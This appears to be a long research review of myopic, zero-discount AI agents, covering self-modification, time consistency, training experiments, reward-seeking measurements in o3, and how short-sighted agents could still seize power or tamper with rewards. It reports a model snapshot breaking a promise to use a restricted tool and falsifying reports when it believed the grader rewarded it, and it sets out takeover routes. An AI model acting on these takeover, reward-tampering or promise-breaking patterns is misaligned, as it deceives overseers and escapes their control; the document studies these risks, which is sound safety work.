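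- The reward might depend on someone's forecast, so that an AI rewarded for software features that a programmer expects to attract users learns to aim for more users.
- Caring about the future might lead the AI to behave in a way that earns more reward today.

As an example of the second process, imagine 100 stamp collectors. Ordinary training adjusts each one every 10 days using its daily rewards. Every 50 days, the developers replace the 50 worst collectors with copies of the 50 best. A collector that gives up a day's stamps to set up a better supply may finish the period among the best and be copied. Developers apply a similar but weaker selection when they compare several training methods and keep the one with the best long-run results. Berglund cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which this kind of selection sometimes had the predicted effect. One reader objected that it would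 select habits that had worked in the past, not necessarily a desire for stamps.

The last route is the most awkward for myopic training because it works through the daily reward. Suppose the AI wants only blue stamps but knows that training rewards every colour. If it cares only about today, it passes up red stamps and gets a lower reward. If it cared about the future, it would collect every colour for now, so that training would not change its preference for blue, and pursue blue stamps later. Training for higher daily reward could therefore make the AI far-sighted. Training could also raise the reward by correcting the AI's preference, but Berglund suggests that lengthening the AI's horizon might be a smaller change.

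None of these stories shows how likely the outcome is. The simplicity argument is weaker against an agent that gives future reward no weight than against one with a deadline, because the first agent's goal doesn't have to specify a date. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, Berglund noted that many people expect myopia by default because training never rewards concern for later episodes. Another commenter thought far-sighted systems would most likely arise because developers would not try very hard to avoid them, and might train for long-term goals on purpose.

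### Would a zero-discount agent make itself patient?

Suppose training did produce an agent with γ = 0 that could rewrite its own code. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent agents will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self is also working towards it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and the policy or goals it will have at the next step. They conclude that being able to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how its changes will affect it and judges the future by its current goals. In one of their examples, the designers want an agent to play chess, but it finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one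 that is always fully satisfied. The agent would make this change if it judged the future by the goals it would have afterward, but not if it judged by its current goals, because it would see that the change leads to worse chess.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, similarly showed that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, and that the same holds for its discounting. These results may not mean that a short-sighted agent would stay short-sighted, because Everitt and colleagues assume a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. At zero, the agent has no reason to preserve its goal.

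To see why, suppose the factory agent makes one unit today whatever else it does. Tomorrow it will be able to give up a day's output to install a second machine, which will double output from the day after. Today it can choose the discount factor its future self will have.

| Future self | What it does tomorrow | Value to an agent with γ = 0.99 | Value to an agent with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (γ = 0.99) | Installs the machine | 197 | 1 |
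| Zero-discount (γ = 0) | Runs the factory | 100 | 1 |

The patient agent would give up as much as 97 units today to stay patient. The zero-discount agent neither gains nor loses by becoming patient, because everything its future self does comes after the present step. The same is true if it builds a separate successor instead of changing its own code.

Its choice then depends on how it breaks ties. Hibbard's agent changes itself only if the change strictly increases value, which is reasonable because any other change would take effort and bring no improvement. Under that rule, a zero-discount agent does not change itself. But a tiny gain today would be enough to change its decision, as with the choice of electricity supplier.

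Patience is therefore easier to keep than short-sightedness. Suppose a short-sighted agent has a one in a thousand chance each day of making itself patient for some incidental reason, such as a software upgrade that speeds up today's work. After 1,000 days, the chance that it has done so at least once is about 63%. Once patient, it has a strong reason not to change back.

In the comments on the 2021 post, Hubinger listed self-modification and the creation of far-sighted agents among the details that a theory of myopia would have to deal with, but thought they were not very hard. Hubinger cited LCDT as evidence. This is a decision theory in which an agent treats its choices as unable to influence any other agent, so it would see no benefit in building another agent. Joe Collman, another commenter, agreed that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove but expected it to be too broken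 to be useful. For example, an LCDT agent that has to simulate people would assume that nothing it changed elsewhere in the simulation could affect them.

A simpler remedy is to penalise the agent for changing itself. Everitt and colleagues considered this and found it unnecessary for the agents they studied, which already had reason to preserve their goals. They also noted that some changes are useful, such as making the code run faster, and that it may be hard to write a rule that permits only those. A zero-discount agent has no such reason to preserve its goals, but a very small penalty would deter it if its overseers noticed the change before the step was over.

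Short-sightedness might also end without the agent deciding to end it. In the 2019 discussion of giving an AI a short half-life of utility, one critic argued that such an artificial limit would not last, because an AI that made better use of the world's resources would eventually replace one that did not.

### Time consistency at a discount factor of zero

Another argument is that an agent will rewrite itself if its preferences conflict over time. This applies to some ways of discounting, but not to γ = 0. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the definitions needed to distinguish these cases.

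Lattimore and Hutter give the agent a separate list of weights for each step at which it makes a decision. The list for step k gives a weight to the reward at every step from k onwards. An agent is time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the best plan under one list is also the best plan under every later list. They prove that this happens exactly when each later list is a multiple of the first over the steps that both cover.

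For γ between 0 and 1, the weights at step 1 are 1, γ, γ² and so on. At step 2, the weight for step 2 has risen from γ to 1, and every later weight has also grown by a factor of 1/γ. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which plan is best, so the agent is consistent.

At γ = 0, the first list is 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. At step 2, the weight for step 2 has risen from 0 to 1. No multiple of 0 is 1, so by the theorem a zero-discount agent is not time-consistent, which fits Demski's use of inconsistency as the mark of myopia. But the inconsistency is unusual, because the agent at step 1 has no objection to changing its plan later. It rates every plan for step 2 equally, so it may pick one arbitrarily and then choose another when step 2 arrives.

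Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people, produces a real conflict between an agent's earlier and later preferences. It weights a reward n days away by 1/(1 + κn), where κ controls how steeply the weight falls. Many people say they would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, they would rather take the $100 than wait another day for $110. The table compares three agents facing this choice, with a step of one day and κ = 0.2.

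| Agent | Today: $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | On day 30: $100 now or $110 tomorrow | Would pay today to fix the later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95 | 21.5 or **22.4** | 100 or **104.5** | Nothing |
| Hyperbolic | 14.3 or **15.3** | **100** or 91.7 | Up to about $0.99 |
| γ = 0 | 0 or 0 | **100** or 0 | Nothing |

Today the hyperbolic agent prefers the $110, but it knows that on day 30 it will take the $100. It would therefore pay almost a dollar now to commit itself to the $110, for example by rewriting its own discounting. The agent with γ = 0.95 doesn't need to commit itself, because it will make the same choice later as it would now. The agent with γ = 0 is indifferent now to which option it will choose later.

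Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent aware of its own inconsistency could treat its future selves as opponents in a game, with one player for each step. In one of their examples, the first player takes a safe 8 instead of pursuing a plan worth 9, because it expects the second player to spoil the plan and leave the first with 5. If every player has γ = 0, each cares only about the reward of its own step, so none can gain by restraining or outwitting a later one.

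Lattimore and Hutter's clearest example of harmful inconsistency is an agent that counts the present step and the next one equally. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the step after that, and so on, but it can collect only once. At each step it waits for the slightly larger reward, so it waits forever and gets nothing. A zero-discount agent would take the 1/2 immediately. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm from inconsistency by how much the agent loses, according to its original weights, when its later selves abandon the original plan. This loss is always zero for a zero-discount agent.

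### Small mistakes in choosing a successor

Real agents make mistakes, and heavy discounting makes some mistakes harder to rule out. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose choices at the start fall short of the best available value by at most a small amount ε. At every step, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 and can rewrite itself.

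Suppose a bad rewrite causes a loss of δ that begins n steps later. From the starting point, that loss counts as only γⁿδ. The agent's error limit requires γⁿδ to be no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γⁿ, up to the most that the agent could possibly lose, which is 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.001, this gives the number of steps after which the limit no longer rules out a total loss:

| Discount factor | Steps until a total loss is possible |
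|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,146 |
| 0.9 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2 |

Tětek and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises perfectly but discounts the future too heavily does not get worse in this way. It keeps choosing successors that serve its own short-sighted preferences. The danger comes from combining small errors with heavy discounting.

They do not cover γ = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, but the same reasoning applies. Later losses count for nothing, so even a perfect optimiser could choose a successor that wastes all future output, or one that plans a takeover, without making a mistake by its own standards.

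The results describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say they do not expect every such agent to do so badly. For small discount factors, the worst case they can construct may also be much milder than the limit allows. Their model assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that people cannot correct it.

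## Whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted systems: the experiments

Whether a zero-discount agent would stay short-sighted matters only if training can produce one. The obvious method is to set γ to zero in the training algorithm. This usually works in very simple systems, but other parts of the training process can still make the system take later reward into account. The evidence on language models is less direct, because most experiments measure how a model answers questions about the future or prepares for its next words, rather than what its goals are.

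### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small test of whether a learner trained with γ = 0 ignores later reward. They had in mind systems such as news recommenders. A recommender trained to predict clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience into people whose clicks are easier to predict. Changing the audience raises the score only later, so a short-sighted learner should have no incentive to do it.

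The test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, an agent plays each round against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. Its rewards are as follows.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
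| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5, but a learner with γ = 0 should still defect. Krueger and colleagues count the learner as failing the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

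The agent's whole policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. The researchers first trained it with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely when a higher reward follows it. With γ = 0, these agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

### How selection brings the future back

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had γ = 0, but large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate.

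Cooperation emerges partly because selection operates over a longer period than the learners do. When the learners are compared, one that has just cooperated has a higher reward. To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE that optimized the summed reward of the last few steps. Cooperation appeared only when that sum covered more than one step.

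However, population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step and is collecting the benefit. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and the process copies it over a second agent. At the next step, the second agent defects after having cooperated and earns 0.5, while the first defects after having defected and earns −0.5. The process then overwrites the first defector with the second, and the three cooperators survive.

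The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action. While it keeps cooperating, it earns 0. When it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and −0.5 every time after that, until the estimate for defecting falls below the one for cooperating and the agent switches back. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and extending some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 did not change this.

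Those failures occurred after Krueger and colleagues gave the agent a made-up memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and had it begin as though it had just cooperated. Without such a contrived start, Q-learning with γ = 0 always learned to defect.

They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the next learner gets the benefit of the previous one's cooperation. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of plain REINFORCE and eliminated the Q-learning failures. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

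Context swapping did not help in a more realistic simulation, where a recommender chose articles for users. The users' interests shifted towards whatever they saw, and they used the service less if they disliked the articles. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At accuracies above 60%, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues think swapping fails here because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best behaviour in one is no longer the best in another.

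An agent that consists of one number has no goals in any interesting sense, so these experiments test which behaviour training reinforces. They show that γ is only one of several things that determine how far-sighted a system's behaviour is. In the comments on *Open Problems with Myopia*, one reader expected standard reinforcement learning to push reward-seeking agents towards defecting in such dilemmas, and selection between whole policies to push them towards colluding. Another thought it might be impossible to encourage myopia through behaviour alone, at least without a better understanding of what training tends to produce, and preferred to constrain the system's internal workings.

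### Do language models prepare for later words?

A language model could learn to do work at one token (a word or part of a word) that is useful only several tokens later, even though its initial training seems short-sighted. In that stage, the model predicts a text one token at a time, and training scores each prediction separately. But when the model makes an error on a later token, training also adjusts the calculations it made at earlier tokens, because the later prediction draws on them.

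In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use "pre-caching" to mean that a model computes information it doesn't need for the next token because it will help with later ones. The alternative, "breadcrumbs", is that the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and some of this happens to be useful later. To tell the two apart, they compared ordinary training with a myopic version, which prevents errors on later tokens from changing how the model processes earlier ones. They prove that myopic training converges on a model that does no pre-caching, but only under mathematical conditions that real neural networks generally do not meet.

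The first experiment used an invented task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number and a switch. If the switch is off, it repeats the number. If the switch is on, it must multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sine of each result, and add up the sines. This is easy if the model works out each sine as the number arrives, and very hard if it has to calculate all ten at once.

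Ordinary training produced models that stored the sines in advance. Their error ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, depending on how often the switch was on. Myopic training gave errors of 0.97 to 1.26, and a model that always answered zero would score 1.26. Ordinarily trained models stored sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored sines were therefore never needed.

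On real text the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million adjustable parameters, on 4.6 million short passages:

| Version of the model | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No use of earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model lost only 0.12, about 6% of the benefit of using earlier tokens. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but fell behind as the passage went on. Wu and colleagues also found that the ordinary model loses only 0.02 in accuracy at the present token by helping to predict later ones.

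Preparation mattered more in larger models. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the disadvantage of myopic training grew with size. They started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way because they did not have enough text to train the large ones from scratch. Even their largest model is tiny by current standards, so the trend is more informative than the size of any one gap.

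This is the clearest demonstration in a language model that myopic training can change how far ahead a system works. However, a model can store a sine for later use without having any preference about later tokens, just as a calculator with a memory key can store a number without having any preference about later calculations.

### Asking a model whether it would wait

The other way to study language models is to ask them questions. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used multiple-choice questions about traits that might make advanced AI risky. One group of questions, labelled "myopic reward", offers a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later.

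Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used these questions to test whether they could adjust the trait by changing a model's internal activity. They ran Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one ended with the short-sighted answer and the other with the patient one. They averaged the differences in internal activity between the paired prompts to get a "steering vector", which they added or subtracted while the model answered new questions. The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter version gave to the short-sighted answer on 50 questions.

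| Instruction to the model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Be short-sighted | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Be far-sighted | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Without steering or instructions, the model was about equally likely to give either answer. A one-sentence instruction shifted its answers more than the steering vector did, and using both shifted them the most.

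They also trained the 7-billion-parameter version further on the patient answers, and GPT-4 rated its free-form replies for short-sightedness on a ten-point scale. This training reduced the average score from 1.65 to 0.92. But adding the steering vector after the training raised the score to 6.00, higher than the 4.38 it produced in the original model. Training had changed the model's usual answers without removing its capacity to give the opposite ones. If developers trained a model to give short-sighted answers, patient answers might be just as easy to recover.

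### How current models trade sooner against later

More recent studies borrow their methods from economics. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) gave models the "Patience versus Impatience" test and checked whether each model chose consistently and could solve the problem when it had a single correct answer. The February 2026 update covered models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The great majority of the recent ones did well on both checks, and rewording the prompt in 36 ways had little effect on how patient a model appeared.

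Language models' answers can be more patient than people's. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard 27-question survey about choosing between money now and money later. In the hyperbolic formula, people had a steepness κ of about 0.013, so a payment loses half its value to them when it is delayed by about 77 days. The models' κ was below 0.005, so the same loss takes a delay of more than 200 days.

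The preference also depended on circumstances. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models reason in writing before answering, a model with 4 billion parameters became more impatient and one with 8 billion became more patient. They also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, in some cases with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller payment could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small open model they studied most closely, chose the late payment about half the time when there was a deadline, and its choice depended on the order of the options. The most capable commercial models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the payment that met the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. Some smaller Claude models did so too, but they used a simple rule that failed when the deadline was later.

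Steering still works on newer models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector at one layer of Qwen3-4B, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Reversing the direction of steering switched open-ended replies between advice about urgent problems and long-range strategy. Stronger steering made the writing worse.

Other studies suggest that these results do not always hold for language models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a smaller sum today or a larger one later, and steered some of them towards sadness. Several of the models steered this way did not consistently choose to wait more often when the extra money was larger relative to the delay. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites a study by Cedro and colleagues that found that models differ in how they trade waiting time for money, and one by Yan and colleagues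 in which models' estimates of the value of travel time closely matched people's.

### What a stated preference shows about goals

The match with people suggests that models have learned from human writing how people make such choices. A model in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller amount in one week. It took the earlier payment when that was at least 17 cents, but not when it was 16, which implies that it discounted the later payment by between 15% and 20% for the extra three weeks. When the researchers asked why it had switched, its answer referred to "a common pattern in intertemporal choice" among people. That answer may not describe what caused the choice, but it is consistent with the model reproducing human behaviour.

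An answer of this kind is poor evidence of how the model weighs its own reward, because the money in the question is not the model's reward and the four-week delay in the story does not delay the score for answering. If training rewards prudent advice, a zero-discount agent that cares only about giving the rewarded answer will recommend waiting for the larger sum, even though it gives its own later reward no weight. A patient agent with long-term plans could give the same answer.

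The answers are still useful for other purposes. A model that manages someone's savings will presumably act on something like the preferences it states, and people who rely on it would want to know if a change of wording could reverse them. The deadline test also measures a skill that any planner needs. To learn about a model's goals, though, researchers would need to make its own reward now conflict with its reward later, as Krueger and colleagues did with their one-number agents.

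### Reward for the episode or return for the action

In *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 Redwood Research essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen distinguishes two kinds of reward that a reward-seeking model might pursue. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" aims for high reward over the whole episode and chooses each action to serve that aim. A "return-on-the-action seeker" aims to get as much reinforcement as possible for its present action, regardless of how much its other actions receive.

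Basic reinforcement learning reinforces each action according to its return, which is the discounted sum of rewards from that action onwards. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of an episode. Suppose an episode has three actions, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. If the discount factor γ is 1, the return on each action is 1, which is also the reward for the whole episode. A model that seeks return will then act the same at every step as one that seeks the episode's reward, so training can't favour either. If γ is 0.9, the returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but each action still gets the most reinforcement when the final reward is as high as possible.

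A return-on-the-action seeker is therefore not necessarily short-sighted. Under ordinary training, its return includes the rewards that follow the action, so it will plan for the end of the episode. It becomes a zero-discount agent only if its return consists solely of what it receives for the present step, as it does when γ = 0 or under MONA, which rewards each action by its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval.

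MONA can also separate the two kinds of seeker. Imagine a model that writes tests for a program and then the program itself, with these scores:

| Choice at the first step | Approval for the tests | Reward for the program | Total for the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | **1.7** |

Under ordinary training with γ = 1, the return on the first step is the total reward, so both kinds of seeker write trivial tests. Under MONA, the return on the first step is only the approval. A return-on-the-action seeker therefore writes thorough tests and receives 0.9. A reward-on-the-episode seeker still prefers the total of 1.7, so it writes trivial tests and receives 0.7 for that step. MONA thus reinforces trivial tests less than thorough ones, which over many episodes should favour the return-on-the-action seeker.

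Mallen cautions that MONA need not produce either kind. It might instead produce a model with a mixture of habits that happen to earn approval. The earlier MONA experiments measured behaviour, so they do not show which of these occurred. Mallen also finds return-seeking somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, because the model has little room to work out what would benefit each token. Developers might still produce return-seekers by accident, because many training algorithms limit how much a single update can change an action's probability, and these limits can give the actions in an episode slightly different incentives.

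Mallen suggests that if MONA did produce a return-on-the-action seeker, developers could set the approval to zero when they deploy the model, and tell it so. The return on every action would then equal the reward at the end, and the model would plan as well as one that had always sought reward for the whole episode. This would recover the usefulness lost to short-sightedness, but by making the model look ahead again. Any remaining safety would come from the difficulty of taking over the world in one action, and of coordinating a longer attempt when the model chooses each action only for that action's return. Mallen does not put much trust in these difficulties.

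### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

Mallen's distinction matters only for models that pursue reward, so we need to know whether any do. A model that pursues a high score will behave the same as one that pursues what its developers intended, as long as the score rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tells them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

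Researchers make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks. If each copy follows the style it believes the grader prefers, the difference between them is large, and the size of that difference measures how reward-seeking the model is.

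The experiment only works if the model believes that its grader and another party want different things. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about only one party at a time, and the models inferred that the others would agree. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers put the information in training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model might recognise a statement about its grader as a test.

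To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests for reward. On one feature of coding style, the shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in the cheating one. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted much less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

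Højmark and colleagues then examined snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their behavior changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership.

The largest effect was on honesty. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, depending on what it had learned about the grader from the invented documents.

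| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was honest mainly when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The result was similar in a second evaluation, where refusing to falsify a report to regulators would harm the model.

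The exact percentages call for caution. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents reduced how often the model broke promises, probably because all of them discussed honesty. The measurement covers coding tasks, where training pressure is strong, and a model might give graders less weight in ordinary conversation. The snapshots also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. But the change between early and late snapshots is large, and it supports the idea that more reinforcement learning makes a model give more weight to its score.

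### What this implies about time horizons

Evidence that models seek reward strengthens the case for myopic training. A model that acts only from habit could keep its long-range habits after the discount factor γ is set to zero. A reward-seeking model is more likely to adapt, because only the present step's reward then counts.

The o3 results do not show how far ahead the model looks. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Suppose three models believe the grader rewards finishing the task. One seeks reinforcement for its present action, another seeks a high score for the episode, and the third seeks to survive training so that it can pursue its own goal next year. All three would break the promise. The 78-point difference measures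 how much the late snapshot responded to the grader and is compatible with any of these horizons.

The same technique might separate them if researchers changed a different belief. They could teach one copy of a model that graders have power over what happens to it later, and teach another copy that graders have no such power. A model whose only goal was the present reward should behave the same either way.

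Mallen discusses another approach, the "honest test". Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training process inside an isolated computer system, and tell it that they may not deploy it if it misbehaves. A model that wants only reward for the current episode should set its reward to the maximum regardless of the consequences, while one that wants influence after training should turn the offer down. The test puts present reward in conflict with the future, much like the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*.

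The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model might reasonably suspect that its developers would interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Developers could try to build a reputation for honesty, but Mallen warns against training models on the results of such tests, because a reward-seeker might learn to distrust the next offer. Training could also replace the reward-seeker with a model that declines the reward because it wants to remain in use, in which case the test would have created longer-term goals.

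## How an agent that cares only about the present could still do great harm

Suppose training produces an agent whose goals are myopic and stay that way. The agent won't give up anything today for a takeover that benefits it next year. But a takeover might benefit it today, or someone else might reward it today for helping with theirs.

### Takeovers that fit into a single step

In the factory example, a takeover that lasts T days and multiplies output by V is worthwhile to the agent if its discount factor γ is above V^(−1/T). With V = 10³⁰, the threshold is about 0.5 for a takeover that takes 100 days, 0.001 for one that takes 10 days, and 10⁻³⁰ for one that takes a single day. A discount factor of exactly zero still rules out the one-day takeover, because the extra output begins on the second day. But it gives no protection against a takeover that succeeds before the first day is over,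 because the extra output is then part of the present step's reward, which an agent counts in full whatever its discount factor.

Even if the agent controlled the world for only the last second of the day, the takeover would beat a full day of ordinary production for any V above 86,400, the number of seconds in a day.

T is a number of steps, not days, so anything that lets the agent do more in one step weakens the protection. Designers might lengthen the step. If they judge the factory once a month, the 100-day takeover lasts little more than three steps. A more capable agent might also work faster. If one agent needed 100 steps to take over the world and its successor needed half a step, only the first would be safe, even though both could have the same goals and a discount factor of zero.

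A language model's action can be as small as one word or one command, and Redwood Research considers it nearly impossible to take over the world in a single action. The risk grows with the amount of work that one reward covers. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a May 2026 essay from Redwood Research, therefore suggests giving AI systems smaller assignments. An agent told to improve one part of a training process on a small budget has less to gain from subverting its developers than an agent told to advance AI in general. But agents with narrow assignments work together less well, like the departments of a bureaucracy.

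The size of the reward also affects whether a takeover is worth attempting. Within a step, the agent compares the reward for honest work with the reward for a successful takeover multiplied by the chance of success. If reward grows with output without limit, and honest work earns 1 unit while a successful takeover earns 10³⁰, any chance of success better than one in 10³⁰ makes the attempt worthwhile. Many training processes cap the reward, however. If scores run from 0 to 1, honest work earns 0.9 and a failed takeover earns 0, the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

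A cap is therefore a good defence against an agent whose takeover attempt would probably fail, but not against one that would almost certainly succeed. Alex Mallen's May essay for Redwood Research makes a similar point about what it calls "fitness-seekers", systems that pursue reward or something close to it, such as being chosen for deployment. People could easily satisfy many of them, for instance by giving them a high score as long as they appeared to cooperate. If that raised the reward for cooperating to 0.99, a takeover would need a more than 99% chance of success to be the better option. But a capable enough system might have that chance, and force might be more reliable than depending on people who could change their minds. Mallen is somewhat sceptical that such an unambitious goal would directly motivate taking over the world.

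### Power that pays today

An agent that gives future reward no weight will buy a machine only if it raises output the same day, but the agent will still have that machine the next day. Suppose the factory agent can take over some neighbouring workshops each morning and so raise its output by 10% the same day. Because the gain is immediate, it will do this every day, and after about 725 days its output will be 10³⁰ times what it was at the start. The agent will have reached the result of a takeover without ever planning beyond the same evening.

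A reader of the 2019 half-life proposal suggested that a series of short-term plans can be as dangerous as one long plan if an AI can use its power to gain more power and make more paperclips at the same time, because both then grow exponentially. The reader thought we would be safer if the AI could use its power for only one of these at a time and if its power grew at a lower rate than its discount rate.

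The factory example makes that condition exact. Suppose each unit of output that the agent gives up today adds k units to its output on every later day. The added output is worth γk/(1 − γ) today, which is more than the unit it costs if

γ > 1/(1 + k)

For k = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.91. The table compares this with two cheaper expansions of the same size.

| Expansion by 0.1 units a day | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
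|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 unit, pays from tomorrow | Expands | Declines | Declines |
| Costs nothing, pays from tomorrow | Expands | Expands | Indifferent |
| Costs nothing, pays from today | Expands | Expands | Expands |

Computing power could fit the last row. An agent with an hour to finish an analysis might seize idle computers to finish in time. It has no reason to want them for later, but it also has no reason to make the effort of returning them, so it starts its next task with more computers than before.

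The middle row covers long plans that an agent can start without giving up anything at all. According to the same reader, an impatient AI will start such a plan to take over the world. This holds for any discount factor above zero, since even a tiny gain is better than none. At exactly zero, the agent is indifferent, and what happens depends on how it breaks ties. If it picks at random, and half of the equally good options at each step would advance a takeover, the chance that it advances a 100-step takeover at every step is about one in 10³⁰.

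A consistent bias in how an agent chooses between actions with equal present reward would be much more dangerous than random choice. Redwood Research points out that a system's motives will probably be mixed, and that a slight interest in long-term power could lead it to undermine the safety of later AI systems if doing so hardly reduced its present reward. Suppose an agent gave the future a thousandth of the weight it gave the present. It would act like an agent that ignored the future whenever the two conflicted strongly, but when its options offered equal present reward, it would choose the one with the greatest future reward.

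### Myopic goals other than reward

The definition of myopic goals doesn't require the agent to care about reward. The agent could care about something else in the present step, and the safety argument would then depend on what that was.

*Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that tries to imitate people but misunderstands them. It sees someone buying paperclips, infers that people like to acquire paperclips, and starts turning the universe into paperclips. Its goal is still to imitate people well in the present. Xu and Hubinger say that myopia can at best help with what an agent intends, and does nothing to prevent mistakes like this one.

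They also point out that for any sequence of actions, however harmful, some myopic goal would produce it. For example, an agent could care at each step only about completing the next stage of a takeover. So knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that such contrived goals matter much in practice. One such goal is to do well in training at every step, but they think this is more complicated than most reasonable training objectives, and they expect no path of gradual improvements to lead to it.

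### Tampering with today's reward

An agent that pursues reward may find it easier to change the reward than to earn it. If a meter counts the factory's output, the agent can make one unit today or alter the meter to show a million. A discount factor of zero does not discourage this, because the false reading raises today's reward. Training with MONA also does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step, so those need other safeguards.

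If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to tamper with that person. Xu and Hubinger mention an agent that maximises approval by changing its overseer's brain chemistry. Decoupled approval, which separates the action from the approval, helps only partly, because an overseer needs information about an action to judge it, and any information changes the overseer's state of mind.

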